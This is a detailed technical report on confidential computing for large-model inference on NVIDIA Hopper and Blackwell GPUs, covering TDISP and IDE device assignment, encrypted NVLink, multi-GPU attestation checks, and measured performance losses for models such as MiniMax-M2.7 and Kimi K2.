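A device puts its interface into the error state when it detects something that undermines its protection. One trigger in the standard is an attempt by the host to move the device's registers to different addresses, and manufacturers can define others. To recover, the hypervisor unbinds the device, the device erases any private data, and the process begins again from the unlocked state. If a model is split over eight GPUs, an error on one would stop the whole model until the VM accepted that GPU again and reloaded its share of the weights. Intel leaves each manufacturer to define how the VM learns of the error.

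The hypervisor can also unbind a device at any time. When the VM gives up a device, it must confirm with the TDX module that the hypervisor has disconnected the device. Otherwise, the VM might reuse memory that the device can still read.

### What direct assignment adds to attestation

In NVIDIA's existing modes, only a ready setting, controlled by software in the VM, keeps the GPU from being used before attestation succeeds. With TDISP, the CPU enforces the attestation result by blocking any GPU the VM has not accepted from accessing private memory. Software in the VM still decides whether to accept the GPU, so a remote owner of model weights still needs the CPU quote. According to Intel's guide, the VM must also verify the device's driver, unless the operating system's measurement already covers it.

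The owner can also check the device. Under Intel's specification, the VM receives the device's full signed record of the measurement exchange and can forward it to a remote verifier. The verifier can check the signature without trusting the software that carried the record. If a more deeply protected component of the device holds the signing key, the verifier doesn't have to trust the part that manages the SPDM session either.

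Direct assignment makes it easier for a compromise to spread from the GPU to the VM, the reverse of the danger that Gu and colleagues warned about. With bounce buffers, a GPU with compromised firmware can read or alter only the data that the VM sends through them. Once the VM accepts a GPU under TDX Connect, the IOMMU uses the same address tables for the GPU as for the VM's own programs, so a compromised GPU could in principle reach most of the VM's private memory. AMD gives the VM more control, since the VM can assign the device a privilege level and its own page tables.

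| | Bounce buffers | TDISP with IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data waits | In shared memory, encrypted | In the VM's private memory |
| What encrypts it for PCIe | Software in the VM and copy engines on the GPU | Hardware at both ends of the link |
| What the host's software can watch | Encrypted data, some commands and completion signals | The setup and the encrypted messages it carries |
| What a compromised GPU could reach | The data that the VM sends through the buffers | Any private memory that the VM has opened to it |

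The third row describes what the standards should achieve, and it depends on NVIDIA's driver moving its command queues into private memory. Gu and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they tested an H100, and NVIDIA offers TDISP only with Blackwell.

### What the protocol does not protect

TDISP and IDE protect the path between the CPU and a device, but not NVLink. A VM that accepts eight GPUs has eight sets of evidence and eight encrypted links to the CPU, yet the GPUs still exchange activations over NVLink. For Kimi K2, these activations come to about 1.7 MB per GPU for every token, while the PCIe link carries a few bytes for the token itself, plus the commands. Most of the sensitive traffic during a conversation therefore never crosses the links that IDE encrypts. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat NVLink encryption separately from the protection of the CPU-GPU path, and Blackwell's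 multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink whether the CPU uses bounce buffers or TDISP.

The protocol also doesn't require a GPU to report which other GPUs it is connected to. An interface report must describe the device's registers, and manufacturers may add their own information, so NVIDIA could include the NVLink connections. With only the standard fields, a VM could verify that it had eight sound GPUs but not that they were connected to each other. Network cards can also support TDISP, which matters for a model spread over several servers, but the protocol admits each card to one VM and does not connect VMs to each other.

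Intel requires encryption for data on the PCIe link, but only protection against tampering and replay for the addresses sent with it. Someone with a probe on the link could still learn how much data moves, when, and to which addresses, but not what the data contains.

The VM also has to trust the device's internal security. TDISP requires a device to isolate a customer's data from the host's controls, but a VM can't test whether the GPU does so. It can only check that the GPU runs firmware whose measurements NVIDIA has approved, and NVIDIA keeps that firmware closed.

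In a December security advisory, Intel (2025) disclosed three low-severity flaws in IDE that its own employees had found. An attacker who controls the host's software could use them to weaken the link's protection.

### What a server needs, and how much of it has shipped

The CPU must support the new protocols in its PCIe ports, its IOMMU and its trusted firmware. The GPU must provide a mailbox for SPDM messages, at least one selective IDE stream and the four states for each interface. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must let IDE traffic through, so an operator may need to replace a switch even though the customer doesn't have to trust it. The host and the VM need suitable operating systems and drivers. AMD also requires the VM to use a virtual IOMMU, which lets the VM clear old address translations without relying on the hypervisor.

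Intel's hardware arrived well before the software. Intel wrote in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell, but that the operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later that year. That estimate was optimistic. In a December advisory, Intel recommended the first production release of TDX Connect, which it still expected to ship with version 2.1 of the TDX module. In February 2026, Intel (2026) still marked its specification for communication between the VM and the hypervisor as a draft. The June 2025 architecture specification also contains a leftover note in which an editor asks whether device attestation is the tenant's job or the hypervisor's. According to the rest of the text, it is the tenant's, which is the only answer that would protect the tenant from the hypervisor.

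AMD published its design in March 2023 without saying which generation of its processors would support it. Its Linux support is easier to follow, because developers there have divided the work into four phases:

1. encrypting the PCIe link, which involves only the host;
2. locking and accepting the device, including the interface report;
3. giving the device access to private memory and the VM private access to its registers;
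4. attesting the device through its certificates and measurements.

Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, completed only the first phase for AMD. According to the merge notes in the Linux kernel repository, it added link encryption for SEV-TIO and "skeleton support" for TDISP. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by saying that the host can't observe the traffic between a confidential VM and its device. Link encryption protects the data from a probe on the wire, but until the third phase is finished, the data still has to pass through bounce buffers in shared memory.

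Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026) posted *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP*, a set of patches for the second phase. The order of the phases matters to early users because a kernel with only the first three could give a GPU access to private memory before the VM had a standard way to obtain the GPU's certificates and measurements.

Intel's support was further behind. In March 2026, *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026) proposed 31 patches for the first phase of TDX Connect. Xu aimed for Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive". The link-encryption driver needs a virtual device that represents the TDX module inside Linux, and Gao's (2026) code for that device was accepted into a development branch on 22 May. Standard Linux therefore can't have supported even the first phase of TDX Connect before then.

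In their August 2025 white paper for NVIDIA, Nertney and Mandakolathur seem to contradict themselves about whether Blackwell GPUs could already use TDISP and IDE. They present the method as an alternative to bounce buffers for Blackwell GPUs that have a compatible CPU and "supported firmware and driver releases", but later write that systems with B100 or B200 GPUs can use it "in the future". Both statements can be true if the GPUs had the necessary hardware but NVIDIA had not yet released the software to use it. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, published that month, support this reading. They list single-GPU modes for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, as well as Protected PCIe mode for eight Hopper GPUs. All four modes use bounce buffers, and none uses TDISP.

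Direct assignment was thus not a supported NVIDIA feature in August 2025, and the work on Linux shows why it could not easily have become one in the following months. A cloud provider could still offer TDISP before standard Linux supports it by using its own software. NVIDIA's release notes already call for a vendor's modified kernel on Intel hosts, and Microsoft has its own hypervisor. In late 2026, a customer who hears that a service uses TDISP should ask which GPU driver, CPU firmware and kernel it runs, and check that NVIDIA's notes for that driver list the mode. The customer should also ask for the device evidence that the VM checked, because a provider could truthfully advertise an encrypted PCIe link while its VMs still used bounce buffers.

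## Eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink

TDISP protects the path between the CPU and a GPU, but most of a large model's sensitive traffic runs between GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have hardware to encrypt that traffic. On HGX B200 and B300 servers, one confidential VM can hold up to eight GPUs, which encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. NVIDIA calls this mode MPT in its attestation code, which probably stands for multiple-GPU pass-through, since NVIDIA expands the single-GPU label, SPT, as Single GPU Passthrough.

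On a server with eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, someone who taps a connection between two GPUs should see only ciphertext. Protected PCIe mode can't guarantee this. With the encryption on, the switches between the GPUs can no longer help with the model's arithmetic. NVIDIA has published little about how the encryption works.

### What changed on each link

Encrypted traffic between GPUs would have had to pass through the copy engines on Hopper, but Blackwell avoids this. According to a respondent in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, NVLink on Blackwell has its own cryptographic hardware, which works at close to the link's full speed.

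| Part of the server | Hopper in Protected PCIe mode | Blackwell in MPT mode |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU (PCIe) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The same, with TDISP as a planned alternative |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Plain data | Encrypted by hardware in the GPUs |
| NVSwitch chips | Assigned to the VM | Left with the host |
| Fabric Manager | Runs in the VM | Runs on the host or in a separate maintenance VM |
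| GPU memory | Unencrypted, inside the chip package | The same |

The rows on the switches and Fabric Manager follow from the set-up instructions in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026). On a B200 server, the administrator installs Fabric Manager on the host, loads a host driver module that controls the switches, and passes only the eight GPUs to the VM. On Hopper, the customer starts Fabric Manager inside the VM, which also owns the switches. The operator therefore controls the switches and Fabric Manager on Blackwell, which Protected PCIe mode prevents. This is safe only if the switches never handle readable data.

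Administrators also turn the two modes on differently. Protected PCIe mode is an alternative to CC mode, so a Hopper GPU in that mode reports its CC state as "OFF". Blackwell uses ordinary CC mode whether the VM has one GPU or eight, and Nertney gives the same command for both.

In practice, one customer still takes all eight GPUs, as on Hopper. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software, which runs containers inside confidential VMs, require the operator to assign all of a server's GPUs to a single VM in multi-GPU mode. Encrypted links could in principle let two customers share a server, with four GPUs each, because neither could read the other's traffic in the switches. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a VM can have "up to eight" GPUs, which seems to leave room for this.

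### From white paper to working servers

NVIDIA's attestation service accepted Blackwell evidence well before customers could link eight of the GPUs in one VM. NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025) dates the service's Blackwell support to 29 January 2025. NVIDIA's *Compatibility* page lists driver 575 as the minimum for attesting a Blackwell GPU.

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur added a description of the multi-GPU mode on 14 August 2025, presenting it as something NVIDIA "currently supports". But NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, from the same month, allow only one GPU per confidential VM on Blackwell and list no multi-GPU mode for it. The white paper was describing what the hardware was designed to do, which the driver did not yet support.

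In October 2025, NVIDIA released version 2.6.3 of its verifier with changes titled "Blackwell MPT changes", but the driver was not yet available. In the forum thread, a user who had put eight GPUs in a confidential VM found that NVLink did not show up. The respondent said encrypted NVLink on the B200 would arrive in an upcoming release, and the user later confirmed working eight-GPU B200 systems "with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption".

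That confirmation comes from a customer, but NVIDIA's guide supports it. Nertney added Blackwell to the guide on 7 January 2026, and the 6 April edition lists the B200 in multi-GPU mode as supported on AMD or Intel hosts running Ubuntu 25.10. The April edition changed only the terminology, so the January one probably covered the mode too. The working driver therefore most likely appeared between October 2025 and early January 2026.

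NVIDIA's container software supported multi-GPU B200 servers from version 1.0.0 and added the B300 in version 1.1.0. By June 2026, Verma and Drean were running confidential workloads on eight B300s with driver 595.71.05. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes tests on a B300 server with the same driver. The mode works, and a company other than NVIDIA has used it, but neither test covered whether the encryption on the links is sound.

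### What NVIDIA has published about the encryption

NVIDIA's white paper and deployment guide don't name the cipher that protects NVLink. The closest statement comes from Nertney and Mandakolathur, who write that NVIDIA's GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM "across all its ingress and egress paths". That would include NVLink if taken literally, but the statement appears in an explanation of how the H100 resists attacks, and it can't be true of every path because the same paper states that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode.

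AES-GCM would be the natural choice, and its authentication tag matters. AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of pseudorandom bits, so without the tag, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Someone with a device on the link could then tamper with partial sums, as on Hopper, but could not read them. Verma and Drean state as a principle of confidential computing that all data leaving a chip must be authenticated, but they did not test this on NVLink.

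NVIDIA also hasn't documented what creates the keys for the links. The driver in the VM could generate them and send each GPU its share through the SPDM session. The GPUs could also agree on keys with each other directly, as the driver and a GPU do when they open that session. If Fabric Manager handled the keys, the encryption would not protect data from the operator, who runs Fabric Manager.

How the GPUs get their NVLink keys determines what keeps outside GPUs out of the group. If the driver distributes the keys, only GPUs that hold a session with the VM can join. If the GPUs negotiate keys by themselves, each one has to check both that NVIDIA made its peer and that the peer belongs to the same VM. Checking only the manufacturer's certificate would let in any of the operator's other genuine NVIDIA GPUs.

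It is also unclear how often the NVLink keys change. The white paper describes automatic key replacement in general terms, but the August 2025 release notes exclude it for Blackwell in single-GPU mode, and neither document discusses NVLink keys. When serving Kimi K2, each GPU contributes about 1.7 MB to all-reduces for every token, or about 150 TB a day on a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second. If the keys last as long as the VM, an eavesdropper could collect petabytes of data encrypted under them.

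There is better evidence that the switches don't see plaintext. Verma and Drean write that NVSwitch is outside Blackwell's trust boundary, though it was inside Hopper's, and that this is why multicast doesn't work in confidential mode. The set-up instructions fit their account because they leave the switches with the host, which NVIDIA would have little reason to do if the switches handled readable activations. This conclusion is still an inference from how the system behaves, and NVIDIA's white paper says only that "the NVLINK pathway is also encrypted".

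The host's control of the switches may create a privacy risk that Hopper customers don't face. The host can presumably count the traffic on each port, and with expert parallelism that volume depends on the text. Tensor parallelism produces much the same traffic for any token, so the host would learn little from the counts beyond how busy the model is.

### Why the switches can no longer add

NVSwitch chips can do arithmetic on the data they forward. NVIDIA calls this feature NVLink SHARP (NVLS), and programs use it through the multicast functions in CUDA. In an all-reduce, each GPU sends its partial result to the switches once, the switches add the eight results, and each GPU receives the total.

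Confidential mode on Blackwell turns multicast off because a switch can't add numbers it can't decrypt. Simple copying would probably fail too. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, only one of seven receivers could decrypt a copied message. A key shared by the whole group would make copying work, but the switches still couldn't add the encrypted numbers.

The GPUs have to do the adding themselves, and NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, falls back to passing data from GPU to GPU in a ring or a tree. In the ring method, each of $N$ GPUs splits its partial result of $S$ bytes into $N$ pieces. The GPUs pass the pieces around the ring, adding as they go, until each GPU holds one finished piece of the total, and then pass the finished pieces around again. This takes $2(N-1)$ steps, and each GPU sends

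$$2 \cdot \frac{N-1}{N} \cdot S$$

bytes in total. For eight GPUs that is 14 steps and 1.75 times the data that each GPU would send to a switch that could add. Kimi K2 needs 122 all-reduces per token, so the ring would take 1,708 steps and have each GPU send about 3 MB per token instead of 1.7 MB. A tree needs fewer steps for small messages. With either method, the additions also occupy GPU processing units that could be working on the model.

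The loss mainly affects tensor parallelism. Verma and Drean note that multicast does little for expert parallelism, where GPUs exchange different data with different partners and have nothing to sum.

Engineers often combine several operations into a single "fused" GPU program. If that program expects a multicast workspace, serving software can't use any of it in confidential mode and falls back to separate, slower operations. NVIDIA fixed this for SGLang, a widely used serving program, by replacing the multicast workspace with ordinary shared GPU memory. The developers of other serving software have to make similar changes themselves, which weakens NVIDIA's promise that existing programs should run unmodified.

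Verma and Drean cite Blackwell's lack of multicast as one reason it loses more speed than Hopper in confidential mode. The August 2025 release notes complicate this explanation, because they list six multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too, including those that create a multicast group and add a GPU to it. Hopper's design allows the switches to add values, since they are inside the trust boundary, but customers using driver 580 may not have been able to use this feature. A later driver could restore multicast on Hopper without weakening the design, but to restore it on Blackwell, NVIDIA would have to bring the switches back inside the trust boundary.

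### Attesting eight Blackwell GPUs

The process begins like the single-GPU one, except that the driver in the VM opens eight SPDM sessions. Nertney warns that the driver has to stay loaded. If it exits, the session keys are lost, and the GPU cannot start a new session until someone resets it, which also erases the weights in its memory.

The verifier then collects a signed report from each GPU. Its October 2025 code goes through 30 checkpoints per GPU, from finding the device to comparing its measurements with the reference values. The checkpoints are the same for Hopper and Blackwell, but the code looks up the driver's reference values differently. It assumes a Hopper chip is a GH100, but reads a Blackwell chip's name from the GPU's report because that generation includes several chips.

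The new release also lets the verifier read a mode flag in the report, set to SPT, MPT or PPCIE. The flag is part of the SPDM message that the GPU signs, so the host can't change it. After checking all the GPUs, the verifier fails the whole group if some are in SPT mode and others in MPT mode. The release also fixed an older check that treated any multi-GPU setting as Protected PCIe mode and would have misread Blackwell's.

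| | Hopper in Protected PCIe mode | Blackwell in MPT mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU reports | 8 | 8 |
| Switch reports | 4 | None |
| CPU quote | 1 | 1 |
| Check on the group | Are the GPUs wired to the attested switches? | Does any GPU's mode conflict with the others'? |
| NVIDIA's software | A dedicated PPCIE verifier | The general GPU verifier |

A Blackwell customer thus has nine signed items to check, compared with thirteen for Hopper. The customer no longer has to trust the switches, so the four switch reports and the topology check that tied the switches to the GPUs are no longer needed.

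The mode check that replaces it is much weaker. It does not count the GPUs or require any of them to be in MPT mode, so eight GPUs in SPT mode would pass. That is probably harmless, since GPUs in SPT mode don't support communication with each other. The model would fail to run or run very slowly, but its activations would not leak. The check also works only on GPUs that the customer submits together, so eight separate requests would never trigger it. A careful customer would submit all eight reports with one nonce, require eight different device identifiers, and read the mode flag in each report.

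Even then, the flag records the GPU's mode, not the state of its links. The customer has to trust NVIDIA's closed firmware to encrypt every NVLink connection whenever the flag reads MPT.

The verifier's code decodes five special fields from a GPU's report: the number of measurements, a list of switch identifiers, the mode flag, the chip's name and the format version. The switch list offers a signed basis for Hopper's topology check, a basis that NVIDIA's description of the check left unclear. None of these fields lists the other GPUs in the group. Eight valid reports and eight SPDM sessions show that the VM controls eight genuine GPUs in MPT mode, but not that each GPU shares its link keys only with the other seven.

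Since April 2025, NVIDIA's attestation service has also offered version 3.0 of its claims about each GPU, which reports more of the checks individually. Customers can therefore see more easily which check a GPU failed, but the mode check applies to the group, not to any one device.

A customer who relies on NVIDIA's service alone should still confirm that the CPU quote has been checked. In its account of the B300 tests, NVIDIA writes that the service verifies a bundle combining the GPU's report with the CPU's measurements, but the service's release notes up to August 2025 mention functions only for GPUs and switches. Intel (2026) lists groups of B200s among the GPUs that its combined CPU and GPU procedure covers.

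## What encryption costs: a 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200 GPUs

Verma and Drean found no earlier measurements of how much confidential computing slows Blackwell GPUs, and published their own in June 2026. The same month, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported a throughput loss of about 3% for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. One catalogue lists the paper under Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026).

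Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. They don't say what the company sells, but its name suggests that it benefits if customers believe confidential computing adds little overhead, and the paper ends with advice on deploying it. The other Blackwell measurements also come from interested parties: NVIDIA, Tinfoil and Phala, a confidential-computing company. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not audit security, so a serious flaw in the encryption would barely change their results.

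### How the test worked

The server has two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s. For each comparison, Asad and Grunseid ran the same model from the same disks on the same GPUs, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. Two settings change between these runs, CC mode on the GPUs and Intel TDX protection for the VM, although they describe this as changing a single variable. Each result therefore includes the overhead of encrypting the CPU's memory.

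They also found two sources of measurement error. An early run showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses 2%, because earlier programs had left a GPU in a bad state. They then rebooted the machine between runs. CUDA's usual timer can also return negative values in CC mode, because NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timing to prevent information leaks, so they used the GPU's global clock or ordinary elapsed time instead. They did not time attestation or VM start-up, or measure anything between servers.

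The paper expands MPT, the label for Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, as "Multi-Party Trust", which is not the reading that NVIDIA's other labels suggest.

### The cost of each command

Asad and Grunseid model the overhead of encryption as a fixed amount each time the CPU sends the GPU a command, plus an amount that depends on how much data the GPUs exchange over NVLink.

The CPU controls the GPU by sending commands, most of which tell it to run one small program, such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid measured the time to send a command using a test program that contained no serving software. Encryption raised it from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12 microseconds. The new time is about 4.6 times the original; the "3.5×" in their table is the increase alone. Waiting for the GPU to finish took 1.6 to 1.7 microseconds with or without encryption.

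Encryption adds almost no overhead to the arithmetic itself. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who work at Phala, ran 96,000 consecutive matrix multiplications on a B300 and found a difference of about 0.1%.

A server produces text in decode steps, each of which adds one token to every active conversation. Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM on one B200 with eight conversations. Without confidential computing it produced 1,772 tokens a second, so a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. With it, the rate fell to 1,179 tokens a second and a step took 6.79 milliseconds. The difference is about 2.28 milliseconds, close to what their model predicts for 185 commands per step:

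$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

That is a third of the throughput. A step takes the same 185 commands no matter how many conversations share it, so the loss shrinks as the server gets busier. Asad and Grunseid expect it to fall towards 15% at the batch sizes companies use in production.

The match is less convincing than it looks because they calculated 185 by dividing the measured gap by the time each command adds. They report that this equals the number of pieces into which vLLM splits a step, but they publish no separate count. Their test program, which sends 181 commands per step, fits their timing model less well. Confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds per step, or about 20 microseconds per command.

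They call 12 microseconds a floor, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command with eight GPUs in one confidential group. Verma and Drean saw a similar rise on B300s, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, and found that the overhead roughly doubled between one GPU and several. Hopper showed no such jump. Most of the added time on Blackwell went into preparation before the encryption, and they could not determine why.

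The remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of commands that the GPU replays on a single instruction. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step of their test program as one graph, the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%. Serving software rarely records a whole step this way. vLLM, for example, breaks its graph at every attention layer, which is why so many commands remain.

Yin and Wang instead attribute vLLM's slowdown to small copies from CPU to GPU, each into newly allocated memory. They profiled a 27-billion-parameter model on one B300 and found 1,138 such copies. Confidential mode raised the average time per copy from 32 to 1,389 microseconds, which explained 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that the run lost. They rule out the launching of commands as a cause. The two teams used different models and GPUs, so each may be right about its own case. Under either explanation, software that crosses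 between CPU and GPU less often would benefit.

### The cost of the links

For the second part of the cost, Asad and Grunseid tested the NVLink connections among four B200s.

| Test | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Read by a GPU program | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.0% |
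| Write by a GPU program | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Time for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | about 4 times as long |

The paper reports −10% for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all exchange, which doesn't match its own throughput figures. Asad and Grunseid say these operations supposedly lose less than a plain copy because they overlap many transfers, which hides some of the overhead. With the arithmetic corrected, an all-reduce loses about as much as a plain copy, so there is little difference to explain.

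Small writes matter most for tensor parallelism during decoding, when each all-reduce carries little data. The added delay was about 11 microseconds. Verma and Drean measured 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s, but also 9 to 13 on Hopper H200s, whose links carry unencrypted data, so link encryption can't cause most of the delay. They attribute it to bookkeeping in the GPU's closed firmware, which happens whenever GPUs exchange data in confidential mode. For large transfers, Blackwell kept 89% of its bandwidth and Hopper kept 94%. If the two generations are comparable, link encryption accounts for about half of Blackwell's 11-point loss.

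Kimi K2 runs 122 all-reduces per decode step, so a delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on each one adds 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds to every step. The added time could be higher, because a ring all-reduce passes data along in 14 stages and each stage might add the same delay.

### Serving MiniMax-M2.7

The main serving test used 4-bit weights, tensor parallelism over all eight GPUs, and SGLang with NVIDIA's patches for confidential mode. Thirty-two requests ran at once, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 2,048. Asad and Grunseid ran this test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions. Comparing medians, they found a loss of 3.6% in the first session and 2.8% in the second.

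On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%. Fewer GPUs take part in each all-reduce, so less encrypted data crosses the links. In confidential mode, the four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens a second, against about 2,500 for eight. The extra four GPUs add only about 3% more output, so the choice between four and eight affects the operator's costs far more than the encryption does.

The spare GPUs could serve a second copy of the model. Verma and Drean recommend two four-GPU copies over one eight-GPU copy for services that need quick replies. In their tests of Kimi K2.6 on B300s with unmodified vLLM, the four-GPU version kept 59% of its normal speed with one request at a time, and the eight-GPU version kept 46%. With 128 requests, they kept 73% and 68%.

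A second customer might use the other half of the server. NVIDIA's container software gives all the GPUs to one VM, but Yin and Wang started two confidential VMs with four GPUs each on one B300 server, and both passed GPU attestation. A software problem, since fixed, kept them from running a workload on either VM.

The loss depends heavily on the length of the answer. In the next table, the extra server time per request is the difference between the two modes' server times, each calculated as answer length divided by throughput.

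| Answer length | Tokens/s, off | Tokens/s, on | Loss | Extra server time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 9 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, first session of five | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 30 ms |
| 2,048 tokens, second session of five | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 23 ms |

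The last three rows describe the same test. The paper reports a fourth result for it, a 4.8% loss, in a series that varies the number of requests. Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in a single run at about two percentage points. The 1.1% loss is therefore low by chance, and 3% is the better estimate for long answers.

Excluding that run, confidential mode adds 23 to 30 milliseconds per request, whatever the length of the answer. Asad and Grunseid trace this delay to the prefill, the phase in which the model reads the whole prompt at once. The all-reduces then carry data for every token of the prompt, so the speed of the links limits how fast the prefill runs. Decoding sends much less data at a time, and a long answer spreads the prefill delay over more tokens.

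But the paper's tests of longer prompts don't fit that explanation well. With answers of 1,024 tokens, the extra time was 22 to 30 milliseconds for a 1,024-token prompt and 17 milliseconds for a 4,096-token prompt. The longer prompt sends about four times as much data through the all-reduces, so it should have added far more time. The extra time looks more like a fixed delay in starting a request, perhaps from the commands and copies involved, than a delay from traffic on the links. Either way, the percentage slowdown is highest for a service that gives short answers.

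The number of simultaneous requests had a smaller effect. The loss was within the noise for one and eight requests and levelled off at 5.4% for 64 and 128.

### When the software isn't ready

Software without the patches loses much more. Asad and Grunseid served Qwen3-8B, a small model, on one B200 with the standard release of SGLang and lost 34% at 16 requests and 39% at 64.

At the end of each decode step, the GPU sends the new tokens to the CPU. Serving software normally starts this copy in the background and prepares the next step in the meantime. In confidential mode, the copy has to pass through a bounce buffer and the software must wait for it to finish, so the GPU runs out of work between steps. In the test with 64 requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

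NVIDIA's patch for SGLang moves the copy to a separate worker thread so that the scheduler can keep running. On a patched server, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% with up to 32 requests. In another test, with ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The comparison with Qwen3-8B isn't quite fair, because a larger model spends longer on each step, so a fixed delay slows it proportionally less. Verma and Drean found a loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one on the same type of GPU. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patches cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matches the speed without confidential computing, so most of the improvement probably comes from the software.

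Yin and Wang recovered more than half of the loss in vLLM without changing any code. On a B300, a 27-billion-parameter model produced 4,522 tokens a second without confidential computing and 3,550 with it. Turning off vLLM's background scheduling raised the confidential rate to 4,104. On an ordinary server, turning it off makes vLLM slower, because scheduling no longer overlaps with GPU work. In confidential mode that overlap never happens, and trying to arrange it only adds overhead.

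Their comparison of two Blackwell GPUs is less encouraging for future hardware. The same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The faster GPU shortens the computation but not the fixed delays, so those delays take up a larger share of each step. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), the older H100 lost only 4 to 8%, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

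Kimi K2.6 in unmodified vLLM on eight B300s slowed down the most. Verma and Drean found that the wait between tokens rose by 118% with one short request at a time and by 49% with 32 requests and long prompts. Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, adds trips between CPU and GPU. Turning it on raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

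Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential computing doesn't affect energy use, because a GPU draws less power while it waits. That holds for well-configured software, but not for the unpatched Qwen3-8B test with 64 requests. There, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell proportionally more, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so the GPU used about 29% more energy per token.

### NVIDIA's figures and a reported 61% loss

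NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a B300 server with the patched SGLang. Across 14 published combinations of prompt length and number of requests, the performance loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the 14 reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA claims in its headline. The average loss was about 4.9% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% for prompts of 8,192.

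These figures are close to Asad and Grunseid's. With 32 requests and 1,024 tokens each of prompt and answer, NVIDIA measured a 6.3% loss, while MiniMax-M2.7 lost 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another. Both teams used NVIDIA's patches, so the agreement is weaker independent confirmation than it seems.

NVIDIA also ran its unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, an SGLang option meant to speed up communication between GPUs. If the option would have made the baseline faster, the table understates how much performance a customer loses by turning on confidential mode.

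gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* gives a far larger loss for the same model. It says the cloud company Verda described a 61% loss in a GitHub ticket, which the research firm SemiAnalysis publicised. The article attributes the loss to Blackwell turning off multicast because the switches can't read encrypted data. The 61% remains unconfirmed, since gentic.news labels the article AI-generated and doesn't give the number of GPUs, prompt length or software version.

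The number is plausible, though, because NVIDIA tested the model with the patch that lets SGLang run its fused all-reduce program without multicast. A server could have lost more than half its speed before the patch and a few per cent after it. In that case, gentic.news was wrong to conclude that no software change could recover the loss.

### How the split changes the cost of long prompts

Tensor parallelism sends every token of a prompt through all-reduces, so long prompts should add more overhead when the GPUs share the attention layers. Asad and Grunseid tested this with 32 requests at a time and answers of 256 tokens. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with each attention layer split over two, and Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism. In the Qwen setup, each GPU handled attention for its own share of the conversations, and only the experts were spread over all eight.

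| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split over two GPUs | Extra time per request | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split | Extra time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 23 ms | 11.1% | 37 ms |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 41 ms | 8.3% | 34 ms |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 47 ms | 2.2% | 15 ms |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 96 ms | 1.9% | 25 ms |

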